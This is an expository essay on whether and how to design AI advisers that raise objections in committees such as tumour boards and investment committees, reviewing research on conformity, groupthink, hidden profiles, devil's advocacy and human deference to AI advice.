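# Designing AI advisers to voice dissent in human committees

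## How committees lose dissent, and what an AI adviser could add

A dissenting AI adviser takes part in a committee's deliberation without a deciding vote, and objects when it finds reason to think the committee is about to choose wrongly. Tumour boards, legal teams and investment committees are starting to use AI advisers, and designers can build them either to help a group agree or to point out what it is missing. The case for building in dissent comes from older research, which found that human groups often decide without hearing the doubts and facts their own members hold.

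A planning meeting on 4 April 1961 is a well-documented example. President John F. Kennedy's advisers were discussing a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), a Harvard teaching case, describes the meeting. Senator J. William Fulbright, whom Kennedy had invited, spoke against the plan. Without opening Fulbright's points to discussion, Kennedy polled the advisers in a way that seemed to call for a yes or a no. Nobody voted no, though several later claimed to have had serious doubts. Kennedy did not poll the junior officials, among them the presidential aide Arthur Schlesinger, who had written a memo against the plan in February. The landing went ahead on 17 April and failed.

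Schlesinger's memo and a harsh one from Under Secretary of State Chester Bowles to the Secretary of State both predate the landing, so their doubts were not invented in hindsight. Schlesinger had stopped pressing the point because a professor new to government would only have gained a reputation as a nuisance. Vague wording hid other doubts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan "a fair chance". The general who had led their study meant "not too good", but the civilians took the phrase as approval. Part of the plan's appeal was that a beaten landing force could escape into the mountains. The planners had since moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, which was surrounded by swamps and eighty miles from the mountains. Nobody pointed this out, and on 8 April Kennedy was still counting on the mountains as an escape route.

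### Conformity and the single ally

Conformity means giving up one's own answer because most or all of the others give a different one. To measure it, the psychologist Solomon Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated seven to nine students together and asked each to say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one were working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The 123 real subjects went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, compared with an error rate below 1% without the pressure. About a quarter of them never yielded. In interviews afterwards, some of those who had yielded said they had concluded that they were wrong. Others had suspected that the rest were following the first speaker, but went along anyway.

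In Asch's experiments, subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and the rate stayed roughly flat as the majority grew to fifteen. Unanimity mattered far more than the size of the majority. When Asch gave the subject one partner who answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their former rate.

In one variation, the partner dissented from the majority but was even further from the truth, and the subjects' errors still dropped to 9%. So a dissenter can be wrong and still free other people to say what they see. In another, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. The subjects' errors jumped to about the level of people who had faced a unanimous group throughout. When the partner instead left the room, with the excuse of an appointment, errors rose less. An adviser that objects and then gives in may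 therefore leave a doubter about as likely to go along with the majority as if it had never objected.

Asch's basic finding has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 subjects and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also found 38% conformity on political statements, and cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications in which the average was 25%. But most answers under pressure were independent, which textbooks tend to leave out, as *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* reports that Asch's subjects disagreed with a unanimous majority two-thirds of the time, and with a majority that was above 80% but not unanimous 95% of the time. A committee in which one member has already dissented therefore has much less need of an AI to do so. Asch's subjects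 could also see the right answer, whereas members of a real committee usually can't, so a mistaken objection might mislead them as well as free them to disagree.

### Groupthink

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis drew partly on the Bay of Pigs to argue that the wish to agree in a close-knit group can become so strong that members stop appraising the alternatives realistically. He considered cohesion the main condition for groupthink, necessary but not sufficient. Groupthink also required faults in how the group worked (isolation from outsiders, a leader who announces a preference early, no set procedure for weighing options, members of similar background) or a situation that put the group under strain, such as a serious outside threat or a recent failure.

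Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. The group believes itself invulnerable and does not question its own morality. It explains warnings away and holds its opponents in contempt. Members censor themselves, take silence for agreement and pressure anyone who doubts, and some act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest. Robert Kennedy acted somewhat like a mindguard on 11 April, when he told Schlesinger that the President had made up his mind and added, "Don't push it any further."

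The full groupthink model has weak support. Researchers published fewer than two dozen studies of groupthink between 1972 and 1998, partly because cohesion and the model's other elements are hard to measure. Those studies supported some parts of the theory but did not confirm the whole chain from conditions to symptoms to bad decisions. There is better evidence that leaders do harm by stating their view first than that cohesion plays a central role. Janis also worked mainly from decisions already known to have ended badly, which makes symptoms easy to find but leaves it unclear whether successful groups had them too.

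Even the Bay of Pigs fits Janis's theory unevenly. The administration was less than three months old, so the group had had little time to develop a habit of loyalty. The Joint Chiefs held back because they saw themselves as briefing officers on another agency's operation, which had little to do with team spirit. Dissent did reach the President, from Fulbright in person and from Schlesinger in writing, but the group didn't discuss it. A designer who built an adviser to detect Janis's eight symptoms would be relying on the least tested part of this literature. Janis also recommended appointing a devil's advocate, which later experimenters tested with mixed results.

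### Hidden profiles

A group can also go wrong without social pressure. In a hidden profile, members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) give an example in which three people must choose between A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all eleven are equally convincing.

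| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

Everyone arrives preferring B, having reasoned correctly from what they know. Stasser and Titus argued that discussion often fails to correct this preference, even though each member has new facts about A to offer and nobody has anything new about B. They reasoned that a fact several people know has more chances of coming up, and that people tend to bring up facts that favour what they already prefer.

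An example with invented numbers shows how the two reasons combine. Suppose each member mentions each fact they know with probability 0.4. A fact known to one person then comes up 40% of the time, and a fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The group hears on average 3.2 facts for A and 3.1 for B, so A's large advantage almost disappears. X still narrowly favours A, because the three facts X already knew and the 1.6 new ones make 4.6 for A, against four for B. Now suppose that the members, who all start out preferring B, mention facts for A only half as often. The group hears 1.7 facts for A and 3.1 for B. X ends up with 3.8 facts for A against four for B, and the vote goes to B.

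To test the idea, Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose a student body president from three candidates. Candidate A had eight good attributes and the other two had four each. When everybody in a group read the full profiles, the group chose A 83% of the time. In other groups, each member received only two of A's eight good points and all four of A's bad ones. Those groups held the complete profiles between them, yet they tended to choose whichever candidate most members had favoured at the start. Lu and colleagues later conducted a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports its finding that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information.

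Stasser and Titus's hidden-profile finding is a firmer basis for an adviser than groupthink is. They caution, though, that the "best" choice means the one best supported by the facts the group holds, and those facts can be incomplete. They also chose which members received which facts in order to create a hidden profile, so the experiment doesn't show how often real committees face one.

### Minority influence

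Asch's subjects often said in public what they did not believe, whereas the social psychologist Serge Moscovici was interested in people who come to believe something they do not say. He believed that a small minority could shift a majority's judgments, and his 1969 experiment supported this. According to his later theory of "conversion", people who disagree with a majority mostly compare themselves with the others and comply because they worry about standing out. People who encounter a minority view do not have this worry. If they pay attention to the view, they ask why anyone would hold it, reconsider the matter, and sometimes change their minds in private.

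The minority rarely wins the vote. In about 90% of jury trials, the verdict that leads on the first ballot becomes the final one. A show of hands right after an objection will therefore understate its effect, so anyone testing an adviser needs to ask members for their private opinions before and after the objection. A changed opinion is not necessarily a better one. Minorities have more influence when they are consistent without seeming rigid and, in several studies, when the majority sees them as part of its own group. An AI adviser can be consistent, but it starts as an outsider, which may reduce its influence.

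### Three kinds of committee

A tumour board is a meeting, usually weekly, where specialists recommend treatment for cancer patients. *Registered nurses’ views on consideration of patient perspectives during multidisciplinary team meetings* (Rosell, Melander and colleagues, 2022) describes the routine in Sweden. The chair, most often a physician, presents the case, the other members add their findings and views on treatment, and the board agrees on a recommendation or asks for more tests. The final decision comes later, with the patient. The 15 meetings in *In Absentia* averaged 4.5 minutes per case, and one covered 55 prostate cases in 15 minutes. In *Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, which covers 822 cases at three British hospitals, surgeons did 47% of the talking and specialist nurses 4%.

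Both kinds of loss could occur in cancer team meetings. In *Multidisciplinary team decision-making in cancer and the absent patient*, Hamilton, Heaven and colleagues (2016) observed 35 head and neck cancer meetings. Clinicians regularly disagreed about the best treatment, and many wanted to keep the disagreement from the patient, so dissent did not seem to be lacking. But a study of a Swiss cancer centre, *Team functioning across different tumour types*, found that patients' preferences and other illnesses seldom came up, even though in most cases somebody present knew the patient personally. This looks much like a hidden profile. It is less clear whether the missing facts would have changed the recommendation, and some of the nurses whom Rosell and colleagues interviewed thought such facts should be discussed after the meeting.

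Legal teams are hierarchical. Associates research the law and the documents, a senior lawyer decides what to advise, and the client makes the major decisions, such as whether to settle. The person most likely to have read a damaging document is often the most junior on the team. On an investment committee, an analyst or deal team circulates a memo recommending an investment, the members question the people proposing it, and then they vote or the chair declares a consensus. The people who know most about the proposal generally want it approved.

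### Where an AI can sit

An AI system can take part in such a meeting as a background tool, a voting member or an adviser. A background tool answers when someone asks, for example by searching guidelines or summarising a file. This is of little use against a hidden profile, because nobody asks about a fact they don't know is missing. A voting member would have formal power, but the committee would have to decide who is accountable for its vote, and a lone dissenting vote would usually lose anyway. An adviser can speak without being asked, while the humans still make the decision.

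Any of these positions introduces the problem of automation bias, which was absent from the experiments with human groups. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a radiologist to drop a correct reading because the software disagrees, or a board to skip a check on drug interactions because the software raised no alarm. Kennedy's civilians treated human silence the same way when they read the Joint Chiefs' lack of criticism as an endorsement. If an adviser objects only sometimes, its silence can therefore be taken as approval, whether or not its designers intended that.

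The main design choice is the adviser's purpose. An adviser built for convergence summarises the common ground and proposes wording that everyone can accept, which helps a board that must give a patient a single recommendation by the end of the morning. In the example of X, Y and Z, however, it would summarise a conversation mostly about B and make the group more committed to the wrong choice. An adviser built to find what the group is leaving out would look for a2 to a7 and raise them, provided that someone had written them down where it could read them. It could also state an objection to the leading option, the one most members currently favour, and so give a silent doubter the ally that Asch's subjects had.

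Members may well find an adviser that converges on their view more pleasant, and they may talk more when an adviser objects, but neither reaction is evidence about the quality of the decision. Objections also take time. If a committee spends four and a half minutes on each patient, a one-minute objection takes up more than a fifth of the discussion, and the patient gains nothing from it if the leading option was already right.

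## Deciding whether a committee needs an added dissenter

Organisations were adding dissenters to committees long before AI, usually by giving one person the job. The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood, and abolished the traditional position in 1983, as the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In research on groups, a devil's advocate is a member assigned to argue against the leading option. In dialectical inquiry, the critic must also propose a rival plan. Both are assigned dissent, whereas genuine dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view.

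### Early comparisons with consensus

Much of the early work compared these two methods with consensus, in which a group discusses a problem until everyone can accept an answer. In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) counted 52 studies in the fifty years after Mason's 1969 study of dialectical inquiry. The paper cites a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan among the evidence that both methods can improve decisions.

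In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) followed middle managers through several rounds of strategic planning in a laboratory. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made significantly better decisions than consensus groups, and the two methods did equally well. Members of groups using either method reported rethinking their assumptions more, but they were less willing to accept the group's decision. Practice improved the decisions and cut the time they took, so a committee may gain more from a dissenter after its first few meetings. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups using either method produced better recommendations than their average member, and concluded that these methods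 use members' abilities better than consensus does.

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also found that people who had heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who had not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). But Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that, throughout this research, devil's advocacy also gives the discussion a structure, and the structure may be what helps. If so, a chair could get much of the benefit from a better agenda.

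It isn't clear whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better. According to Fjermestad, case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. The field studies mostly involved practising managers working under a leader, and the experiments mostly involved students without one. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994) reports an experiment with 25 groups in which devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but slower planning. When all the members scored low on a measure of complex thinking, devil's advocacy groups made worse recommendations than the other groups, and their members took part less equally. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two business-game experiments, with students and managers, in which dialectical inquiry left companies better placed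 for the long term and participants more satisfied. The choice between the methods probably matters less than the weakness they share, that everybody knows the critic is objecting only because the role requires it.

### Assigned and genuine dissent

Nemeth had doubted the devil's advocate technique for years before testing it. For the first experiment, Nemeth and three graduate students at Berkeley seated people in groups of four, separated by partitions, and let them communicate only by computer. Each group had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight ranges that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to more than $525,000. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. Each participant received messages that seemed to come from the other three members, but the experimenters had written them in advance. Two members always agreed with the participant.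 In some groups the third argued for a high sum, either as a real opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a genuine dissenter had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides about equally. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of their initial position, so the exercise seems to have helped them convince themselves that they were right. Genuine dissent was also better at changing people's attitudes directly, according to the original abstract reprinted in *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?*.

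Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested the devil's advocate under more favorable conditions. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every condition. Some participants believed the accomplice was a genuine dissenter. Others knew the accomplice was playing devil's advocate, and either did not know the accomplice's real view, knew that it was the majority's, or knew that it matched the script. In the last case, the accomplice differed from a genuine dissenter only in having been assigned the role. Participants produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when they believed the dissent was genuine. The devil's advocate made no significant difference, whatever participants knew about the accomplice's real view.

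In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. Others can't change that person's mind, so they don't try very hard. An AI adviser instructed to always object would be in much the same position, however good its arguments were.

Both experiments measured what people thought of, not whether they decided correctly. A balanced list of thoughts about a compensation claim is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the decision was correct. The dissenters also followed a script and could not reply to anyone, whereas a real devil's advocate can.

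There is also some evidence from employees and managers. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 of them, from companies and public bodies, into groups of three. In some groups all three favoured the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far each group looked for information that supported the option it already favoured. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent this one-sided search, apparently in part because it made members less confident. This too measures how groups work rather than how well they decide, but a committee that requests only favourable reports is plainly at risk of deciding badly.

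Assigned dissent did better in a study of escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. Groups escalated less when their members already disagreed and they also used a devil's advocate, possibly because the role gave the minority permission to press its case. Some losing projects recover, so less escalation isn't always better, and Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups' restraint was rational.

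An assigned critic seems to be a weak substitute for a real one. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, also calls the evidence for devil's advocates mixed and says they improve group performance far less than genuine dissenters. A committee whose members all agree can still try to make the assigned criticism more genuine. At Finchwood Capital, an investment firm that Nemeth described to Schlitz, the firm chooses a stock, then spends several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, and the memo has to stand up to questioning. Nemeth considers this about as close to genuine dissent as a firm can get without a real dissenter. Several days of work may well persuade the writer of some of the objections. Nemeth did not say how the memos had affected the firm's returns.

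### When the dissenter is wrong too

A committee that adds a dissenter can't know in advance whether the dissenter will be right. Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help with hidden profiles even when every member favoured a wrong option. Their 1985 experiment did not support this. Groups set up to contain two rival camps found the best candidate 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups set up to agree. But the researchers had tried to create disagreement by handing out different facts, and Brodbeck and colleagues later calculated that at most 15 of 57 groups ended up with the intended mix of preferences.

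Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people what they preferred before putting them into groups. They recruited 447 students to play members of an airline's selection committee, which had to choose one of four pilots. Candidate C had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student saw only some of these attributes. In what they saw, C had three strengths and three weaknesses, while every rival had four strengths and two weaknesses, so most students preferred a rival. The researchers then formed three kinds of three-person groups: those whose members agreed on a wrong candidate, those whose members disagreed but all preferred wrong candidates, and those whose members disagreed and included one who preferred C. They told the groups that each member held some unique facts and that one candidate was clearly best, and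 they required a unanimous choice. A comparison set of groups had all the facts from the start. Some groups were lost to faulty videotapes, which left 135.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose C | Facts about C that came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members had all the facts | 19 | 19 (100%) | not applicable |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) | 46% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) | 58% |
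| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 26 (62%) | 77% |

Dissent therefore helped even when nobody held the right answer. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were so few groups. A rough 95% interval for the difference between 7% and 26% runs from 3 to 35 percentage points. About three quarters of the groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong still chose the wrong pilot. A dissenter who favoured C helped much more, despite having no better information than the others. It made no difference to the decision whether one member stood against two or all three disagreed.

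Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes for groups that agreed, and they mentioned 71% of the facts instead of 54%. One unanimous group compared preferences and chose without mentioning a single fact. Once the researchers allowed for how much a group had discussed candidate C, disagreement itself had almost no further effect. A mistaken dissenter helped because the argument happened to bring out facts about C, whom nobody was defending.

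For a chair, the main limitation is that the majority was wrong in every group except those with all the facts. The experiment therefore measures how often dissent corrects a bad decision, but not how often it spoils a good one. Suppose a committee's leading option is right in 80 decisions out of 100, and a dissenter raises the success rate in the other 20 from 7% to 26%. That would add about four correct decisions, but the gain would disappear if the dissenter also talked the committee out of the right choice in four of the 80, or 5%. If the committee were right more often to begin with, an even lower rate would cancel the gain.

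The dissenters were also ordinary members with opinions of their own, so the experiment tested the make-up of a group, not what happens when someone adds a critic to a group that agrees. An AI adviser with a well-founded objection might have a similar effect, but that is an extrapolation.

Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, repeated much of the design with 30 groups of three people who knew each other. Klocke varied whether members disagreed and also trained some groups to look out for one of two biases: neglecting facts that only one person knows, or favouring one's first preference. The training used a jigsaw puzzle. In one version, the important pieces were those that only one player held, and in another, players had to abandon the colour they had first used. Both kinds of training led groups to discuss more facts, but neither improved the final decision.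 Dissent helped only the ten untrained groups, and this effect was significant only by a lenient statistical standard.

The number of facts a group exchanged had almost no correlation with how well it chose. Groups made better decisions when members took seriously the facts that only one person had known, or that counted against their own favourite. Klocke warns that the sample may have been too small to detect some effects. Even so, the training would have looked successful if judged by how much people talked.

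### Red teams

A red team is a group whose job is to attack another group's plan. Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recommend red teams, and Nemeth describes them as a more intense form of devil's advocacy in which teams try to defeat each other. A devil's advocate usually sits in the meeting, knows roughly what the other members know, and has to keep working with them afterwards. Red team members have allies, and if the team works separately, it has time to look for information the committee didn't have.

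The US Army's handbook for red teams describes methods of criticism. In a key assumptions check, the team lists everything that must be true for the plan to work and asks how sure its members are of each one. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that the plan has failed and write down why. Both methods give members a more definite task than disagreeing, and a committee could use them without setting up a separate team.

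Red team members are still assigned to dissent, so Nemeth's objection applies to them too, although people who have spent a week finding flaws in a plan may come to believe their own criticisms. None of the experiments described above compared a red team with a single devil's advocate, so a chair can't use them to judge whether a red team is worth the extra people and time.

### What dissent costs

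Disagreement made the pilots' discussions about 70% longer. At the same ratio, a tumour board that sees 30 patients for four and a half minutes each would run more than an hour and a half over. The extra time might be worth it for two or three difficult patients, but hardly for all 30.

Dissent can also weaken a group. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that genuine dissent tends to reduce cohesion and that some members may disengage from the task or the group. Schweiger and colleagues found lower acceptance of decisions among the managers they studied, which matters most when the people who make a decision also have to carry it out.

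Dissenters often become unpopular. According to Nemeth, organisations turn to role-play because they want the benefits of dissent without the dislike. Even bringing up a new fact can hurt a member's standing. According to research that Klocke reviews, other members tend to see a person who mentions things nobody else knows as less competent. An AI adviser has an advantage here because it has no career to protect, so it can raise a point that would have given a junior member a reputation as a nuisance. But if the members come to resent the adviser, they may stop listening to it.

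The broadest evidence comes from surveys and studies of teams. Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, combined 211 samples and found a slightly negative correlation, −0.09, between disagreement about the task and team performance. The correlation was −0.28 for personal friction and −0.38 for struggles over status within the team. These correlations don't establish that conflict hurts performance, since teams may quarrel because they are doing badly. The results for task disagreement also varied widely across settings. In the eight samples that measured decision quality, its correlation with task disagreement was positive, at 0.19, but the 95% interval ran from −0.29 to 0.67, which is consistent with anything from real harm to a large benefit.

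Yuan and colleagues also found that disagreement about the task was associated with worse performance in samples where it was more closely tied to personal friction. De Dreu and Weingart say that disagreement before a discussion seems to help, but that the benefit soon breaks down as the conflict becomes more intense. A committee whose members already take objections personally should probably deal with that before adding another source of objections.

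### Finding out what is wrong

A committee that makes poor decisions may be silencing doubts, failing to pool facts, or sharing a blind spot. To tell these apart, a chair can ask members to write a short private note before each discussion. The note gives the member's preferred option, the chance that it is wrong, the best reason against it, and any relevant fact the others may not know. After the meeting, someone other than the chair compares the notes with what people said. Once the outcome is known, the chair adds it to the file. None of the experiments above tested this procedure, but it is meant to detect the failures they found. Members have to trust that nobody will use the notes against them, or they will censor what they write too.

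**Silenced doubts.** The notes contain objections that nobody raised. For example, four of the seven members of an investment committee might privately put the chance of a loss above 40%, while the minutes show a unanimous vote in favour. Such a committee needs a way to bring out its genuine dissent rather than an imitation of it. The easiest way is for the chair to read out the anonymous doubts before stating any view. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend leaders who invite participation, and a norm of critical discussion. In one experiment that Klocke cites, Postmes, Spears and Cihangir encouraged such a norm by first having groups discuss a policy that nearly everyone disliked. The groups then made better decisions on a different problem. If people still keep quiet, an adviser that speaks first could be the ally they lack. The escalation study suggests that a devil's advocate may also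 be more useful here than in a committee that really agrees.

**Unpooled facts.** The notes contain facts that never came up, some of which count against the leading option. Members may be willing to speak but not realise that they know something new. An objection would bring out these facts only indirectly. Klocke lists some more direct methods that have improved decisions in experiments, such as telling everyone who is the expert on what. According to Collins in *Improving deliberation*, this helps because an expert label makes it clear that the person has something to contribute. Another method, having the group rank all the options instead of picking a favourite, worked in face-to-face groups but not in online ones. Asking members to share facts before they state preferences has had mixed results. Where the facts are in documents, an adviser that reads the file and lists what nobody has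 mentioned would be more useful than one that argues. Klocke's results are a reason to check that members then give those facts some weight.

**A shared blind spot.** The notes agree with each other and with the discussion, and the decision fails for a reason that nobody wrote down. This problem is the hardest to detect because it appears only in the outcomes. Encouraging members to speak won't help, since they have no unspoken objections. More argument won't help much either. Mistaken dissenters helped somewhat in the pilot experiment because some members already had the missing facts, but here nobody does. The committee needs someone who knows something different, such as an outside specialist, a new member with another background, or a red team with time to investigate. An AI adviser can fill this role only if its information and errors differ from the committee's.

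A committee can have more than one of these problems. Private notes and a change in who speaks first take almost no time or money, so it makes sense for the chair to try them before adding an adviser. If members then share the doubts and facts they had held back but the committee still makes bad decisions, a blind spot becomes the more likely explanation.

Many committees don't need an added dissenter. If members already disagree openly, another objector mostly makes meetings longer. The same is true when everyone has read the same complete file and the answer follows from it, as it did for the 19 groups that had all the facts. Routine or easily reversed decisions rarely justify the time. A committee whose leading option is nearly always right also has little to gain, but that is hard to establish from a short record. A committee that is wrong in 14% of its decisions still has about a one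 in twenty chance of getting 20 in a row right. A chair who finds nothing in the first 20 sets of notes should therefore keep collecting them for the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

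## Allowing for the committee's deference to AI

A chair who decides to add an AI adviser also needs to know how members will react when it disagrees with them. If they tend to do what it recommends, its correct objections will prevent bad decisions, but its false ones will overturn good decisions. If they tend to ignore it, neither will happen. How much the adviser helps therefore depends on how often it is right and on whether members defer to it more when it is right than when it is wrong.

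Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both reactions. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the answer of CORA, an AI system that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and 35% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong.

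These physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they did much worse when a source seemed to support the bad advice. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support in the citations. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been the more plausible ones. Still, a designer who has the adviser cite its sources can't count on committee members to notice when a source doesn't prove the point.

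### When professionals receive wrong advice

Other researchers have planted errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% did. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their top diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the loss on the other three was probably about twice as large.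 The trial had no group without access to AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment in which professional tutors who saw only an AI's label made the wrong choice 66.0% of the time when the label was wrong. Online workers did so 75.5% of the time. People who saw no AI suggestion were wrong significantly less often on the same questions.

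Experience reduces deference to AI but doesn't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions from a supposed AI were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

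Some studies have found much less harm. In a randomised trial in lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 observations, or 0.6%. Reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) caught most of the wrong recommendations but followed some, and their overall accuracy improved. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where an analysis of physicians' notes did not reliably distinguish physicians who had the chatbot's help from those who did not.

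Much of the difference probably comes from how often the AI was wrong. In the trials with planted errors, 30% to 50% of the recommendations were wrong once the errors began, whereas a good diagnostic tool makes few errors for its users to follow. The trials with planted errors are the better guide for a dissenting adviser, because it speaks only when it disagrees with the committee, and those are the cases where a generally reliable AI is most likely to be wrong. If an AI and a committee are each right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and their errors are independent, each will be right in only half of the cases where they disagree.

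### Groups with an AI

Committee members may not catch each other's mistakes about the AI. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared groups with individuals, using 326 online workers who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Some worked alone, and others discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several American states have used. Groups followed the algorithm more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two did not differ significantly in accuracy.

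In the chat logs, people used the algorithm's prediction as a starting point for their own, and groups that couldn't agree used it to break the tie, which may partly explain why they deferred to it. An adviser that breaks ties has, in practice, the deciding vote that the committee meant to keep for itself. Groups whose members had more varied styles of thinking relied on the algorithm less but were no more accurate.

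Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found the opposite. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students, 22 of whom worked alone and the rest in six teams of four. A simulated AI gave the right answer to 13 of the puzzles. Its wrong answers misled the teams less than the individuals, and the teams also finished with more correct answers. Six teams are too few to overturn the result of Chiang and colleagues, and a difference between the tasks could explain the conflict. Team members can check a proposed solution to a logic puzzle, but people in a chatroom can't check whether a defendant will reoffend, and tumour boards and investment committees usually can't check their answers either. The students had also written down private answers before seeing the AI's.

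Experienced teams can use AI advice well. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 skilled players formed nine teams, each with two AI teammates. On the questions they answered together, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw each AI's suggestion, stated confidence and reasoning before making a final decision. Wrong suggestions led them to abandon a correct answer in 1.7% of cases, and they missed a correct suggestion in 3.9%. Together, the humans and AIs did better than either did alone. But when they disagreed, relying on the AIs' stated confidence to pick the right answer worked hardly better than chance. The players also had many chances to learn what their AI teammates were good at, and a board with a new adviser would not have had those chances.

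### Several AIs at once

A committee could consult several AIs instead of one, in the hope that their errors would cancel out. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people panels of one, three or five AIs. Each participant judged 50 profiles, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. They answered, read each AI's prediction and explanation, then answered again. Every AI was right 70% of the time, though not on the same cases.

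Three AIs were better than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. Whether the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table gives the results for panels of three when the participant's first answer differed from the AI majority's.

| Task | Kept a right answer, AIs unanimous | Kept a right answer, one AI dissenting | Switched to the right answer, AIs unanimous | Switched to the right answer, one AI dissenting |
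|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

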